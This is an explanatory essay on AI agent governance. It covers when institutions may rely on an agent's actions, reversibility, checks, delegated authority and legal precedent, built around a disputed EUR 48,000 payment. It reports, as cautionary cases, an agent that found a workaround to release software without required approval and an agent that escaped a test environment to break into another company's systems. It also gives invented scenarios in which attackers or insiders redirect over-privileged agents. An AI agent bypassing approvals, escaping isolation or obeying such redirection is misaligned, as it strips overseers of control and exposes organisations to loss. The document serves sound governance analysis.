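# When an institution may act on an AI agent's output: authority, human sign-off, verification and liability

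## What happens between an instruction and an agent's action

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through several steps, using a language model to plan the steps and other programs to carry them out. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Companies and public bodies now use agents to answer customers, process insurance claims, release software, keep accounts and sometimes send money. Agents raise two questions that ordinary office software rarely did: when may an organisation let an agent act on its behalf, and who bears the loss if the action was a mistake? The answers depend largely on what happens after somebody gives the agent an instruction and before anything changes outside it.

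Definitions of an agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as commonly having some independence in planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps. Older programs that follow fixed rules can also count as agents, but the ones relevant here are built around a language model, which causes most of the difficulty.

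### How an agent works

An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts its plan, repeating this loop until it has finished or needs a person's input. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorize the expense and file it through the company's system. When the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent has no information about the cap, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. With permission, it reads the policy, revises its plan and continues, although nobody specified these extra steps in advance.

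A language model can only produce output such as text, so in the "acts" part of the loop it produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool (a database query, an email service, a bank transfer) and fills in the details. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a manual page for programmers, the model never runs anything on its own. Ordinary code receives the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, documents the same arrangement, in which the application first sends the model a prompt and a description of the available tools.

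An agent has an unpredictable part, the model, and a predictable part, its tools and access rules. The model may produce two different plans from the same instruction. IMDA lists several ways a plan can go wrong: it may contradict what the user meant, call a tool that does not exist, or call the right tool with the wrong input. Tools and access rules are usually ordinary code, which a programmer can read and test. They have faults too, but they generally respond to the same request in the same way.

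A company that wants to limit an agent's spending can write "ask before paying more than EUR 10,000" into its instructions, but compliance is then as uncertain as everything else the model produces. The company can also put the limit into the payment software, which will refuse a larger request whatever the model has written. IMDA recommends limits in code wherever possible. Such limits still cover only the routes that somebody thought of. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that draws on a working group of Singapore lawyers, describes an agent that had repaired a fault in a company's software and was ready to release the repair. The head of engineering had to approve releases but was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the repair without approval. The anecdote includes no technical detail, so it is unclear whether the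 approval rule was code with gaps or little more than an instruction.

Two agents with the same model can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA's framework separates an agent's *action-space*, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its *autonomy*, its freedom to choose its own steps. An accounts agent that can release payments has consequential powers even if it must follow a strict checklist, while a research agent that can only write a memo has limited powers even if it browses the web freely.

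### The moment of action

Many systems produce something that a person reads and then acts on. Bank of Singapore, the private-banking arm of OCBC, uses agents to read clients' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. Designated staff review the draft and give final approval. If the agent misreads a tax return, a careful reader has a chance to catch the error before anyone acts on it.

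At Dayos, an automation company whose case also appears in IMDA's framework, an employee who has forgotten a password writes to a help-desk agent. The agent proposes a fix, the employee confirms and the agent carries it out, with no engineer involved. The agent's output is itself the action, so a wrong answer takes effect immediately unless someone has built in a pause. A bad memo, by contrast, has to pass through a person's hands first, although that person may approve it without checking it properly.

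The *moment of action* is the point at which a proposed step takes effect outside the agent and can no longer simply be dropped. In the loop above, it comes when the surrounding code executes a tool call, after the model has produced it. Until then, the software can discard a bad step with almost no harm done. Afterwards, somebody has to undo the step or bear the consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that a checkpoint that comes after the payment, the message or the change to a record "records consent too late". Of the 63 public documents about agents it examined, mostly research papers, 40 gave a clear account of the tools and only 6 gave a clear account of where the checkpoints sit. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail rather than at random, and a control that goes unmentioned may still exist. Even so, an outsider can more easily find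 out what an agent can do than when someone could stop it.

The moment of action can be hard to locate. If the company's software holds all payments overnight and releases them at eight, a payment entered at ten in the evening becomes an action only when it is released, because an employee can still cancel it at seven. Reading data inside the company's own systems is mostly harmless, but a query to an outside service discloses information, as when an agent looks up a customer on an external website.

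What an organisation can do after the moment of action depends on the kind of step:

- **Reversible.** An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can move it, at the price of some annoyance.
- **Reversible at a cost.** An agent buys the wrong goods, and the company has a contractual right to cancel within a week. The goods go back, but somebody spends time on it and may have to pay the freight.
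- **Irreversible.** IMDA's examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. A second email can correct the first, but the recipient has read both.

Dayos sorted its own IT requests partly on this basis, and also by how severe an error would be and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent were low in severity and fully reversible, such as password resets. The agent handles these alone, and a reviewer looks at a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, including changes to the chart of accounts, the agent may diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't work on the last 10 per cent, which include security changes and new releases of live software. These figures come from one company's help desk, and a payments department would presumably have far fewer low-severity,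 fully reversible requests.

The classes are also less fixed than the list suggests. An edit to a supplier's record is reversible until another step uses it. If an agent enters a wrong account number on Monday and pays that account on Tuesday, correcting the record on Wednesday doesn't bring the money back. Reversibility can also depend on the recipient. An honest supplier who is paid twice will probably return one of the payments, but a thief will not. Whether a payment can be undone may therefore depend on the recipient's honesty, which is in doubt when the agent pays.

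### How far institutions already let agents act

Official and industry evidence from early 2026 suggests that most organisations were still cautious. In March, the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators (for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications), published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). It describes current deployments as mostly agents that need close supervision and handle a limited number of steps, and gives submitting expense claims as a typical example. Some deployments go further, such as a system launched by the insurer Allianz in which seven specialised agents gather evidence and work together on a single claim for spoiled food.

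Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which customers build on Claude. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible.

These figures come from a single developer, and the classification was done by Claude itself. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent is best treated as an upper limit. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. The figures also count calls rather than tasks. An agent that reads forty records and then sends one transfer adds forty harmless calls to the sample and one irreversible one, so a high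 share of tasks can end in something irreversible even when the share of irreversible calls is low. Even 0.8 per cent of this sample is about 8,000 actions. The data stop in early 2026, while the length of task that agents can complete and the powers that organisations give them have both been growing.

### The payment case

An invented example brings these pieces together. A company has given its accounts agent the goal of paying approved invoices on time and taking discounts for early payment. Late one evening, the agent reaches an invoice for EUR 48,000 from a supplier the company knows well. The invoice is in order, but somebody entered new bank details in the supplier's record that morning, and the record doesn't show where the request for the change came from. The discount expires at midnight, and the finance manager, who would normally decide what to do, is asleep.

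Suppliers sometimes change banks, but fraudsters also send companies false notices of such changes to collect the next payment. Holding the payment until morning needlessly loses the discount if the new details are genuine, while paying tonight sends EUR 48,000 to a fraudster if they are false.

So far the agent has only read things. Next it makes a tool call containing the amount, the account number and a reference. The action happens when the payment software passes that request to the bank and the bank carries it out. It is hard to predict whether the changed details will make the model stop. But ordinary code determines whether the payment software accepts an account number less than a day old, and somebody could have settled that rule months earlier.

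Several parties had a hand in the arrangement, or stand to suffer from it:

| Party | Role | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the language model | The firm whose model plans the agent's steps |
| Tool provider | Supplies the services that the agent can call | The bank or payments firm whose interface turns a request into a transfer |
| System provider | Builds the agent from the model and the tools | The software vendor that sold the accounts agent |
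| Deployer | Uses the agent for its own purposes | The company |
| User | Instructs the agent or works with it | The finance manager |
| Third party | Feels the effects from outside | The supplier waiting for its money |

This list broadly follows IMDA's, which treats the roles as archetypes, so one organisation may fill several. IMDA also includes platform providers, who supply the software for building agents. The parties have unequal control over the agent. The developer can shape the model's general behaviour but knows little about what any one company will use it for, while the company knows exactly what it uses the agent for but has much less opportunity to change the model's underlying behaviour. The supplier has no control over the agent.

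If the agent sends the payment, four questions follow. The first is whether the agent was authorised to make it. The company may have decided that the agent can pay known suppliers without considering a known supplier with a new account, and we can't infer what the company decided from what the software allows. The second is whether anyone checked the new account details. Somebody approved the invoice, but perhaps days ago, when the record still held the old details. The third is whether anyone could have checked. A colleague on call might have reached the supplier before midnight, or a program might have compared the account number with the account holder's name, or there may have been no way to find out in time. The fourth is who bears the loss if the money has gone to a stranger. It could be the company, the vendor, the developer, the bank, or the supplier, who may have had good reason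 to think that the agent spoke for the company.

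## What reliance is, and what would justify it

An institution relies on an agent when it lets an action go ahead because the agent proposed it, without independently establishing that the action is right. In the payment case, the company relies on its agent if the payment software sends the EUR 48,000 only because the agent requested the transfer. Reliance often covers only part of an action. If a colleague has called the supplier and confirmed the new account number, the company no longer relies on the agent for the account number, but it still relies on the agent for the amount, which nobody has recalculated.

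### Use, prediction and trust

A company can use an agent without relying on it. If a finance manager has the agent draft a transfer and then compares every field with the contract before releasing it, she saves some typing but relies on her own check to make the payment.

Prediction is a belief about what the agent will do, and it doesn't require relying on the agent. A manager may predict that the agent will get 995 of the next 1,000 payments right and still hold all of them for review. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers agree with Richard Holton that people can also rely on something happening without believing that it will. For example, a company whose main supplier threatens to stop deliveries at midnight may let the agent pay even though nobody is sure the account number is right. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that this is possible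 because reliance consists in action, so whatever makes the action worthwhile is a reason to rely, whereas nobody comes to trust a person merely because trusting would be useful. A company deciding whether to rely on an agent therefore has to consider the harm a delay would cause and the size of the possible loss, as well as the agent's accuracy.

Philosophers usually reserve trust for relationships in which somebody can let us down. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Annette Baier's view that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. It adds that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Katherine Hawley's example of someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch. That person relies on the colleague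 but has no reason to feel betrayed when there are no leftovers, because the colleague never promised any. On either account, a company that restricts an agent's permissions and reads its logs relies on the agent without trusting it. Engineers use "trust" more loosely. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) defines it as a willingness to delegate once somebody has assessed and bounded the risk, which is close to what justified reliance means here.

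### Why an institution's reliance differs from a person's

A person who accepts an agent's suggestion makes one decision, usually after looking at the particular case. An institution mostly decides in advance, by rule. For example, a company may set its payment software to accept transfers of up to EUR 50,000 to known suppliers. The software then pays every invoice that fits the rule, including kinds that nobody anticipated. The company has to justify the rule itself, and a good result in a single case is little evidence that the rule is sound.

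Even a small error rate produces many errors when a task is repeated often. If the company makes 10,000 payments a year and 0.5 per cent are wrong, it should expect about 50 wrong payments. These may come in clusters. A clerk who falls for a false bank notice makes one mistake, but a rule that accepts changed bank details will fail every time someone sends such a notice, and a fraudster who succeeds once will try again.

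Institutions also owe reasons to the people they affect. Han (2026) points out in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that a lender must explain why it declined a loan. An approval on file may not provide that explanation, because people can approve an output they don't understand. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes recording, with every consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that an outsider can test. For example, an auditor can check "Paid because the supplier confirmed the account by phone on 3 May, otherwise held" by looking for evidence of the call, but has little to check in "Paid because the invoice was in order."

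Lumbroso's examples of this practice come from his own software projects, and he presents them as illustrations rather than evidence. His example of the opposite practice rests on a peer-reviewed statistical study, which found that judges in Virginia used their discretion in ways that varied with defendants' race, even when risk scores were identical. The state did not require judges to record reasons that others could assess, so researchers found the pattern only later, by studying many sentences together.

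### Five premises

Five premises together make a case for letting an agent's action go ahead. They are a reconstruction from the law on expert advice, auditing rules and recent writing about agents, not a legal test.

1. The institution has authorised this kind of act.
2. It has evidence that the agent performs this kind of act reliably.
3. Somebody or something has checked this particular act, or the institution has a stated reason for not checking it.
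4. The worst loss has a limit, and the institution can repair it.
5. An identified person answers for the act.

Suppose every premise holds except authority. An agent finds the office budget empty and pays a EUR 300 stationery bill from the marketing budget instead. It has made thousands of such payments correctly, a clerk has checked the bill, the accounts department can reverse the entry, and the finance manager answers for it. The payment is still wrong because nobody had authorised the agent to spend marketing's money. Even if the marketing department lost nothing else, it lost the right to make that decision itself.

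An AI agent may have handled domestic payments well for a year but have no record with foreign ones. Its company authorises it to pay a first invoice from Brazil. A colleague calls to confirm the account number, the sum is small, the supplier would return any excess, and the treasurer is accountable for the result. But nobody has tested whether the agent deducts the right tax, and the colleague's call didn't cover that. Checking every detail of the payment would have made up for the missing evidence, but then the company would hardly have relied on the agent.

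Suppose next that the company in the payment case has authorised payments to changed accounts, its agent has an excellent record, insurance covers a loss of this size, and the finance manager is accountable for it. A colleague on call could have phoned the supplier in five minutes, but nobody asked her to and nobody can say why. The company has taken a risk it could easily have avoided. Its position would be better if it had decided beforehand that such calls cost more than they save and had recorded the figures, because others could then dispute them.

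Limits on loss matter even when the other conditions for reliance are met. Suppose a records agent deletes customer files when their retention periods end. The company has authorised the deletions, the agent has handled thousands of files correctly, a program checks each date against the retention schedule, and the records manager answers for the work. But the company keeps no backup. If somebody types the wrong year into the schedule, the program will approve every deletion and the company will be unable to recover the files.

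A shop's refund agent may satisfy every premise except the one about a responsible person. The shop has authorised it, tests show that it applies the refund policy correctly, a program checks each decision, and the shop can repay any customer it has wronged. But the manager in charge left and nobody took over. The help desk and the software vendor send customers who complain back and forth, and nobody is responsible for switching the agent off if complaints pile up.

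Naming someone as responsible for an agent isn't enough to justify relying on it either. DeBardeleben argues that the consequences of a bad action fall on the people and organisations around an agent, never on the component that selected the action. A clerk may hesitate over a doubtful payment because she could lose her job, but an agent has no such reason to hesitate. Fear of liability may persuade the company to improve its controls, but only the controls can stop a bad payment before it is made. Whoever answers for the agent therefore needs the power to change its limits before something goes wrong.

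In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu proposes a different list, with five conditions for people who delegate tasks to agents: authorization, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, contestability and the preservation of practical human capacities. He leaves reliability to existing frameworks for trustworthy AI. The premises above don't cover human capacities, which is a weakness. A company could satisfy all of those premises tonight while its staff gradually forget how to verify bank details because they never have to. In a few years it might be unable to make the check. Preserving human capacities matters less for any single payment than for how long the company can safely keep its rule.

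### What a check is worth

Institutions usually skip checks because of cost, and a short calculation shows when that is a good reason. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of wrong payments that a check catches, and *c* the cost of the check.

- Expected loss without a check: *p* × *L*
- Expected saving from the check: *d* × *p* × *L*
- The check is worth making if *d* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c*

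If the error rate is 0.5 per cent and a wrong payment loses the whole sum, the expected loss on the EUR 48,000 payment is EUR 240, averaged over many such payments. A EUR 15 check that catches 80 per cent of errors saves EUR 192, or EUR 177 after its own cost. If it catches only 5 per cent, it saves EUR 12 and is not worth making. The check has to catch at least 6.25 per cent of errors to pay for itself, and a reviewer who approves almost everything may not manage that. Even the check that catches 80 per cent loses money on invoices below EUR 3,750.

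Checks can also delay good payments. If the discount in the payment case is 2 per cent, or EUR 960, and the better check wrongly holds one good payment in a hundred past midnight, the lost discounts cost about EUR 10 per payment on average, and the better check is still well worth making.

The error rate is the least certain of these numbers. If the company knows only that it lies between 0.05 and 5 per cent, the expected loss lies between EUR 24 and EUR 2,400. The 80 per cent check then saves at least EUR 19.20, so the company can order it without knowing the rate more precisely. The 5 per cent check could save from EUR 1.20 to EUR 120, so the company can't tell whether to order it.

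Even a well-measured fraud rate from past payments may not fit the case at hand. An average of 0.5 per cent over all payments is probably too low for an invoice whose bank details changed that morning. If a phone call the next day would settle the matter, waiting costs the EUR 960 discount and avoids a possible loss of EUR 48,000, so it is the better choice once the chance of fraud exceeds 2 per cent. Paying tonight would be better at the average rate, but the changed details could easily raise the chance of fraud above 2 per cent.

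An average also treats a loss that would end the company like any other. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing EUR 20 million has an expected cost of EUR 200, which is less than in the payment case. But a company that could not survive that loss would also lose the benefit of any later payments. It therefore needs a separate limit on the worst loss, such as a cap in the payment software, however small the expected cost.

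A different objection concerns people's rights. A public benefits office might use an agent that wrongly stops payments to 50 of its 10,000 recipients, and save more in staff costs than those 50 people lose. The saving doesn't justify the error to a recipient who now can't pay the rent, because somebody else gets the money. But human officers also make mistakes, so a right never to suffer one would rule out every benefits office. A right to be given reasons, to contest the decision and to have it corrected quickly is easier to defend. The office would have to provide these things however the savings and losses compared, and could use that comparison only to choose among arrangements that provide them.

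### Older rules for relying on experts

Institutions relied on other people's judgement long before they had AI agents, and the law sets some of the conditions for doing so. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs companies incorporated in that US state, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection covers reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence and the company selected the expert with reasonable care.

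Boards rely in this way on accountants, lawyers, investment banks and pay consultants. Good faith is the most important requirement and the trickiest, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). Directors are also not always "fully protected" in practice. The law firm Skadden (2014) found that the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Rural Metro* decision left even conscientious directors with inadequate protection in some situations.

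The section covers outside advice from "any other person", and an AI agent is presumably not a person. If a finance director presents figures that an agent compiled, the board can still claim to have relied on her, and the question becomes whether she had good grounds for presenting them. The rule only protects directors who relied on information, and doesn't determine whether a payment was authorised or who bears the loss.

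Auditors work under more detailed requirements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US public companies, defines a specialist in *AS 1210* as a person or firm with special skill in a field other than accounting or auditing, such as a property valuer. The auditor should assess the specialist's qualifications, experience and reputation, look for ties to the audited company, agree on the work and document the agreement. Afterwards the auditor should compare the findings with other evidence. The amount of review needed depends on how heavily the auditor's conclusion rests on the work, how likely a misstatement is and how skilled the specialist is. These factors roughly match the size of the loss and the error rate in the payment calculation. The current rules apply to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2020. The PCAOB's project history on auditors'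 use of specialists warns that poor oversight of specialists raises the risk of missing a material misstatement.

Neither text mentions AI agents, so the following comparison is an inference from their wording.

| Condition | Can an AI agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Competence in this kind of work | Yes, if tests cover the task, though it holds no professional licence |
| Experience | Partly. It may have handled thousands of cases, but an update to its model can make them a poor guide |
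| Reputation | The vendor has one, and the agent has little of its own |
| Careful selection | Yes. The company can compare products and record why it chose one |
| Objectivity | Uncertain. It owns no shares in the supplier, but its vendor has commercial interests and a malicious document may redirect it |
| Consistency with other evidence | Yes, where the company has other evidence to compare |
| Good faith | This applies to the person who relies on the agent, and someone who knows of a relevant fault can hardly claim it |

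### How much authority a firm can defend

Some institutions have to justify an action months after it happened. Han argues that this limits how much authority a financial firm can defensibly give an agent, however capable the agent is. The more an agent may decide by itself, the more evidence the firm needs of how each decision came about. An agent that summarises a loan application leaves the decision to a human underwriter. If the same agent may refuse the loan, the bank must be able to show an examiner how the refusal came about.

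Han calls the shortfall between the evidence required and the evidence available the *Verifiability Gap*:

*gap* = max(0, *verification required* − *verification available*)

The ceiling is the most authority an agent can have while the gap is still zero. A firm that has exceeded it can reduce the agent's authority, for instance by requiring human approval of large loans, or keep better evidence. This applies even when the agent's decision was correct. If the company's log of the EUR 48,000 payment contains only the words "payment completed", the company will struggle to defend the payment even if the money reached the right supplier.

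The evidence can be an explanation that faithfully traces the action to its inputs and rules, or the ability to reproduce the decision, and some standards demand both. A firm can keep its own records, but the model usually belongs to a provider who may change or withdraw it. To measure the effect of such changes, Han ran 32 constructed financial cases through four successive releases of Claude Opus, whose dates spanned 185 days, keeping the cases and instructions the same. The second release reproduced the first one's usual verdict in every case, but the match fell to 29 of 32 cases (90.6 per cent) in the third and fourth. All the changed verdicts were more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases departed from the first on different cases, so a firm could not tell from the overall figure which past decisions to re-examine.

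Repeatability can also mislead. In another experiment, Han linked copies of a small model into systems of up to 50 agents. The 40-agent system repeated its own verdicts more consistently than the five-agent system, but it escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some that a smaller system had cleared. Its verdicts were more consistent partly because it no longer distinguished between cases.

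These experiments concern repeatability and do not test Han's proposition that, as agents improve, the authority firms grant them will level off at what the firms can verify. Firms could just as well grant more authority and discover the problem at the next inspection. Requiring reproducible decisions may also be too strict, since nobody can rerun a human underwriter, and banks have traditionally defended underwriting decisions by pointing to the person who made them.

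A good file may be enough to justify a payment. It would include the invoice, the account number, when that number changed, the rule the software applied and the name of whoever confirmed the change. If the outcome depended on a fixed rule in code, the company can keep the code and run it again. A file can probably justify less for loan refusals and other decisions that rest on the model's own judgement.

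### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that no evidence or limit would justify fully autonomous agents and that developers should not build them. They distinguish five levels of agent by how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, so people no longer determine which functions exist.

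Mitchell and colleagues examine how giving up human control affects values such as accuracy, privacy, security and safety. More autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but it also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. For example, an agent given access to its owner's bank account for shopping could also drain the account. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy to offset such harms. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research, product descriptions and news reports rather than measured rates of harm. Their analysis gives good reason to think that risk rises with autonomy, but less reason to draw the line at a particular level.

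Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters of full autonomy hope fully autonomous systems could offset human error and irrationality. Some supporters expect general-purpose AI to help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over general-purpose systems.

An agent that can get around its limits by writing code would undermine the case for relying on it, because the company could no longer say what it had authorised or estimate its worst possible loss. Limits outside the agent can still cap the loss: an agent with complete freedom inside an isolated computer and EUR 50 of credit can lose only EUR 50, as long as the isolation holds. In July 2026, as DeBardeleben recounts, an agent in an internal OpenAI test escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face's systems, taking roughly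 17,600 actions over several days. The episode is evidence against treating isolation as a guaranteed limit on losses. It is weak evidence of how often an accounts agent would do anything similar, because OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced attacks and had reduced its refusals.

Most business agents appear to fall outside the proposed ban. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous systems, and the accounts agent is semi-autonomous because it chooses among tools the company has given it. But they define full autonomy in two ways. Their main text describes systems that write and run code beyond predefined constraints, while their table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. Under the table's definition, many ordinary programming agents are already fully autonomous, and the accounts agent would be too if its vendor let it write and run a short script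 to match invoices.

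## Delegated authority: what an institution can hand to an agent, and how the limits are recorded

An institution delegates authority to an agent when it decides what the agent may do on its behalf. The decision may be a board resolution, a written policy or a manager's instruction, and somebody then has to translate it into software settings. The decision can be too vague to translate, and the settings can allow more or less than the decision does.

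### Capability, permission and authority

An agent's *capability* is what it can do if nothing stops it. Its *permission* is what the institution's software lets it do, and its *authority* is what the institution has decided it may do. An agent can have any one of these without the others, though people often use the words interchangeably. IMDA, for instance, gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for an agent's action-space.

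An agent's capabilities can differ from its permissions. The accounts agent can fill in a transfer to any bank in the world, but the payment software rejects accounts outside the EU. The software may also let the agent file tax returns even though the agent regularly picks the wrong rate. An agent can also be capable of a task it has no authority to do, such as writing a competent reply to a supplier's legal threat when the company has reserved such letters for its lawyers.

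When an agent's permissions don't match its authority, the cause is usually neglect. Suppose the board raises the agent's payment limit from EUR 20,000 to EUR 50,000, but the IT department forgets to change the setting. The agent has authority to pay a EUR 48,000 invoice but the system won't permit it, and the company may lose a discount. If the board instead lowers the limit from EUR 50,000 to EUR 20,000 and the IT department forgets, the agent can still pay the invoice without authority, and the company may lose EUR 48,000. The second mistake is also harder to notice because payments still go through.

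Attackers can exploit permissions that exceed an agent's authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an organisation that uses an agent for procurement. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action took place under the agent's identity.

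Security engineers call an agent in this position a *confused deputy*. It has more power than the person directing it, and that person gets it to use the power for them without having to break in. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes them because it has write access to the whole file system and nothing checks whether the insider was entitled to ask. Both scenarios are invented, so they illustrate how such a failure could happen but are not evidence of how often it does.

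The usual remedy is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. But settings can't reproduce every limit on authority. A company can easily write "up to EUR 50,000" into its payment software, but it has to replace "unless something looks suspicious" with facts that software can test, such as the age of an account number, or leave the judgement to the model or a person.

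### Express and implied authority

The law on human agents distinguishes *express* authority, which the principal (the person or company the agent acts for) has put into words, from *implied* authority, which broadly covers whatever else the agent reasonably needs to do the job. A company that tells its office manager to keep the kitchen stocked has implicitly authorised her to pay for delivery, but not to renovate the kitchen. Her position, the custom of the trade and what the company has accepted before help settle doubtful cases. A company may also be bound by an act that it only appeared to authorise, or that it approved afterwards, but the rules that bind it in those cases don't determine what it wanted.

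The agent in the payment case has express authority to pay approved invoices on time and take discounts for early payment. It presumably has implied authority to read the supplier's record, choose the payment date and write a reference. It is less clear whether it may pay into an account whose number somebody entered that morning, but it seems to lack authority to do so without asking somebody first. Implied authority depends on what the company would reasonably want, and hardly any company would want an agent to risk EUR 48,000 to save EUR 960 without asking. The company does want its invoices paid, and a clerk normally uses whatever details the record holds, but a careful clerk would ask if she noticed that the change was only hours old and had no recorded source.

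A clerk learns the unstated limits of a task from colleagues and from earlier mistakes. An agent has its instructions, the data it can access and what its model learned in training, so when its goal is vague, it has to infer the limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise system uptime, which disables security updates to avoid restarts. Whoever set the goal assumed the updates would continue and didn't say so.

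The agencies recommend clear, constrained objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. A list of prohibitions covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw, however, and the agent remains free to do anything else. A list of permitted acts fails in the safer direction, because the agent stops when it meets something new. The accounts agent's goal could become:

> Pay approved invoices of up to EUR 50,000 to listed suppliers, using account numbers that have been in the record for at least 30 days. Hold anything else and notify the finance manager, even if a discount expires.

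The last few words matter most in the payment case. The original goal didn't specify whether catching a discount mattered more than avoiding a risk. If the company didn't rank these aims, the model would have to. IMDA suggests that board members, executives or department heads should define what agents may be used for, while product teams build and test them. A vague goal leaves part of that decision to the engineer who writes the instructions, or to the model.

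Under the stricter wording, every supplier that changes banks waits up to 30 days or until a person steps in, and most of these suppliers will be honest. A company with thousands of suppliers might prefer to let the agent pay a changed account once an employee has confirmed the change by phone.

### Decisions that an institution may not hand over

A private company can delegate most of its routine decisions, subject to its own constitution, its contracts and the law. Public bodies have less freedom, because officials have only the powers the law gives them and often exercise those powers in someone else's name. Australian tax law, for example, lets the Commissioner of Taxation waive interest on late tax. One person can't handle every request, so the Commissioner delegated the power to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer in Hobart named Celantano had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's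 name.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in the Federal Court of Australia, concerned a letter that a tax officer, Celantano, sent in December 2014. Pintarich owed about AUD 821,000 in tax and AUD 335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to waive all the interest. Celantano typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter agreeing to accept a "payout figure" of AUD 839,115.43, including interest. He didn't read the letter before sending it, and later testified that the sentence about interest shouldn't have been there. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then said it had never decided his request, and eventually waived only a small part of the interest.

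All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two nevertheless ruled against Pintarich, holding that a decision to waive interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the waiver; he wrongly believed that waivers above AUD 75,000 needed a more senior officer's approval, and he had put the question aside. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that an attempt to take the case to Australia's High Court failed.

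The third judge, Kerr, thought a decision should depend on what the office did and how others would understand it. Celantano had the authority, the request was before him, and he sent a letter that anyone would have taken for an answer. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter and signs the typed version without noticing that it contains a mistake. If officials could disown such letters by pointing to what they had privately meant, nobody could safely rely on one. He added that automated systems already made decisions without any human mental process, and that the legal concept of a decision had to reflect this.

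The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare. That expectation looks weaker now than it did in 2018, because a public body that lets an agent write and send its letters would routinely send letters no official has read.

The case involved a template, not a language model, and the majority accepted that its description of a decision might not fit every legal question. The court also refused to consider whether the letter bound the tax office as a contract, because Pintarich had raised the point too late. Even so, the ruling creates a problem for an Australian agency that lets an agent grant waivers overnight. If no official has reached a conclusion, the agency may not have made a decision, even when the agent is accurate and the software permits every step. The agency could reply that its officials reached a conclusion in advance, when they approved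 the rules the agent applies. Pintarich's case didn't test that argument, because Celantano had reached no conclusion about waivers, in general or for Pintarich.

Parliament can remove the doubt by passing a law that treats a computer program's decision as the decision of a government agency. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Such a law gives the output legal force but doesn't make it correct. It also covers only the decisions it names, so an agency has to find a provision for each kind of decision it wants to automate.

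An institution should keep some powers from an agent even where the law would allow it to delegate them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and that agents should never change their own privileges. If an agent could choose when to ask for approval, it would in effect have all the authority the approval rule was meant to withhold.

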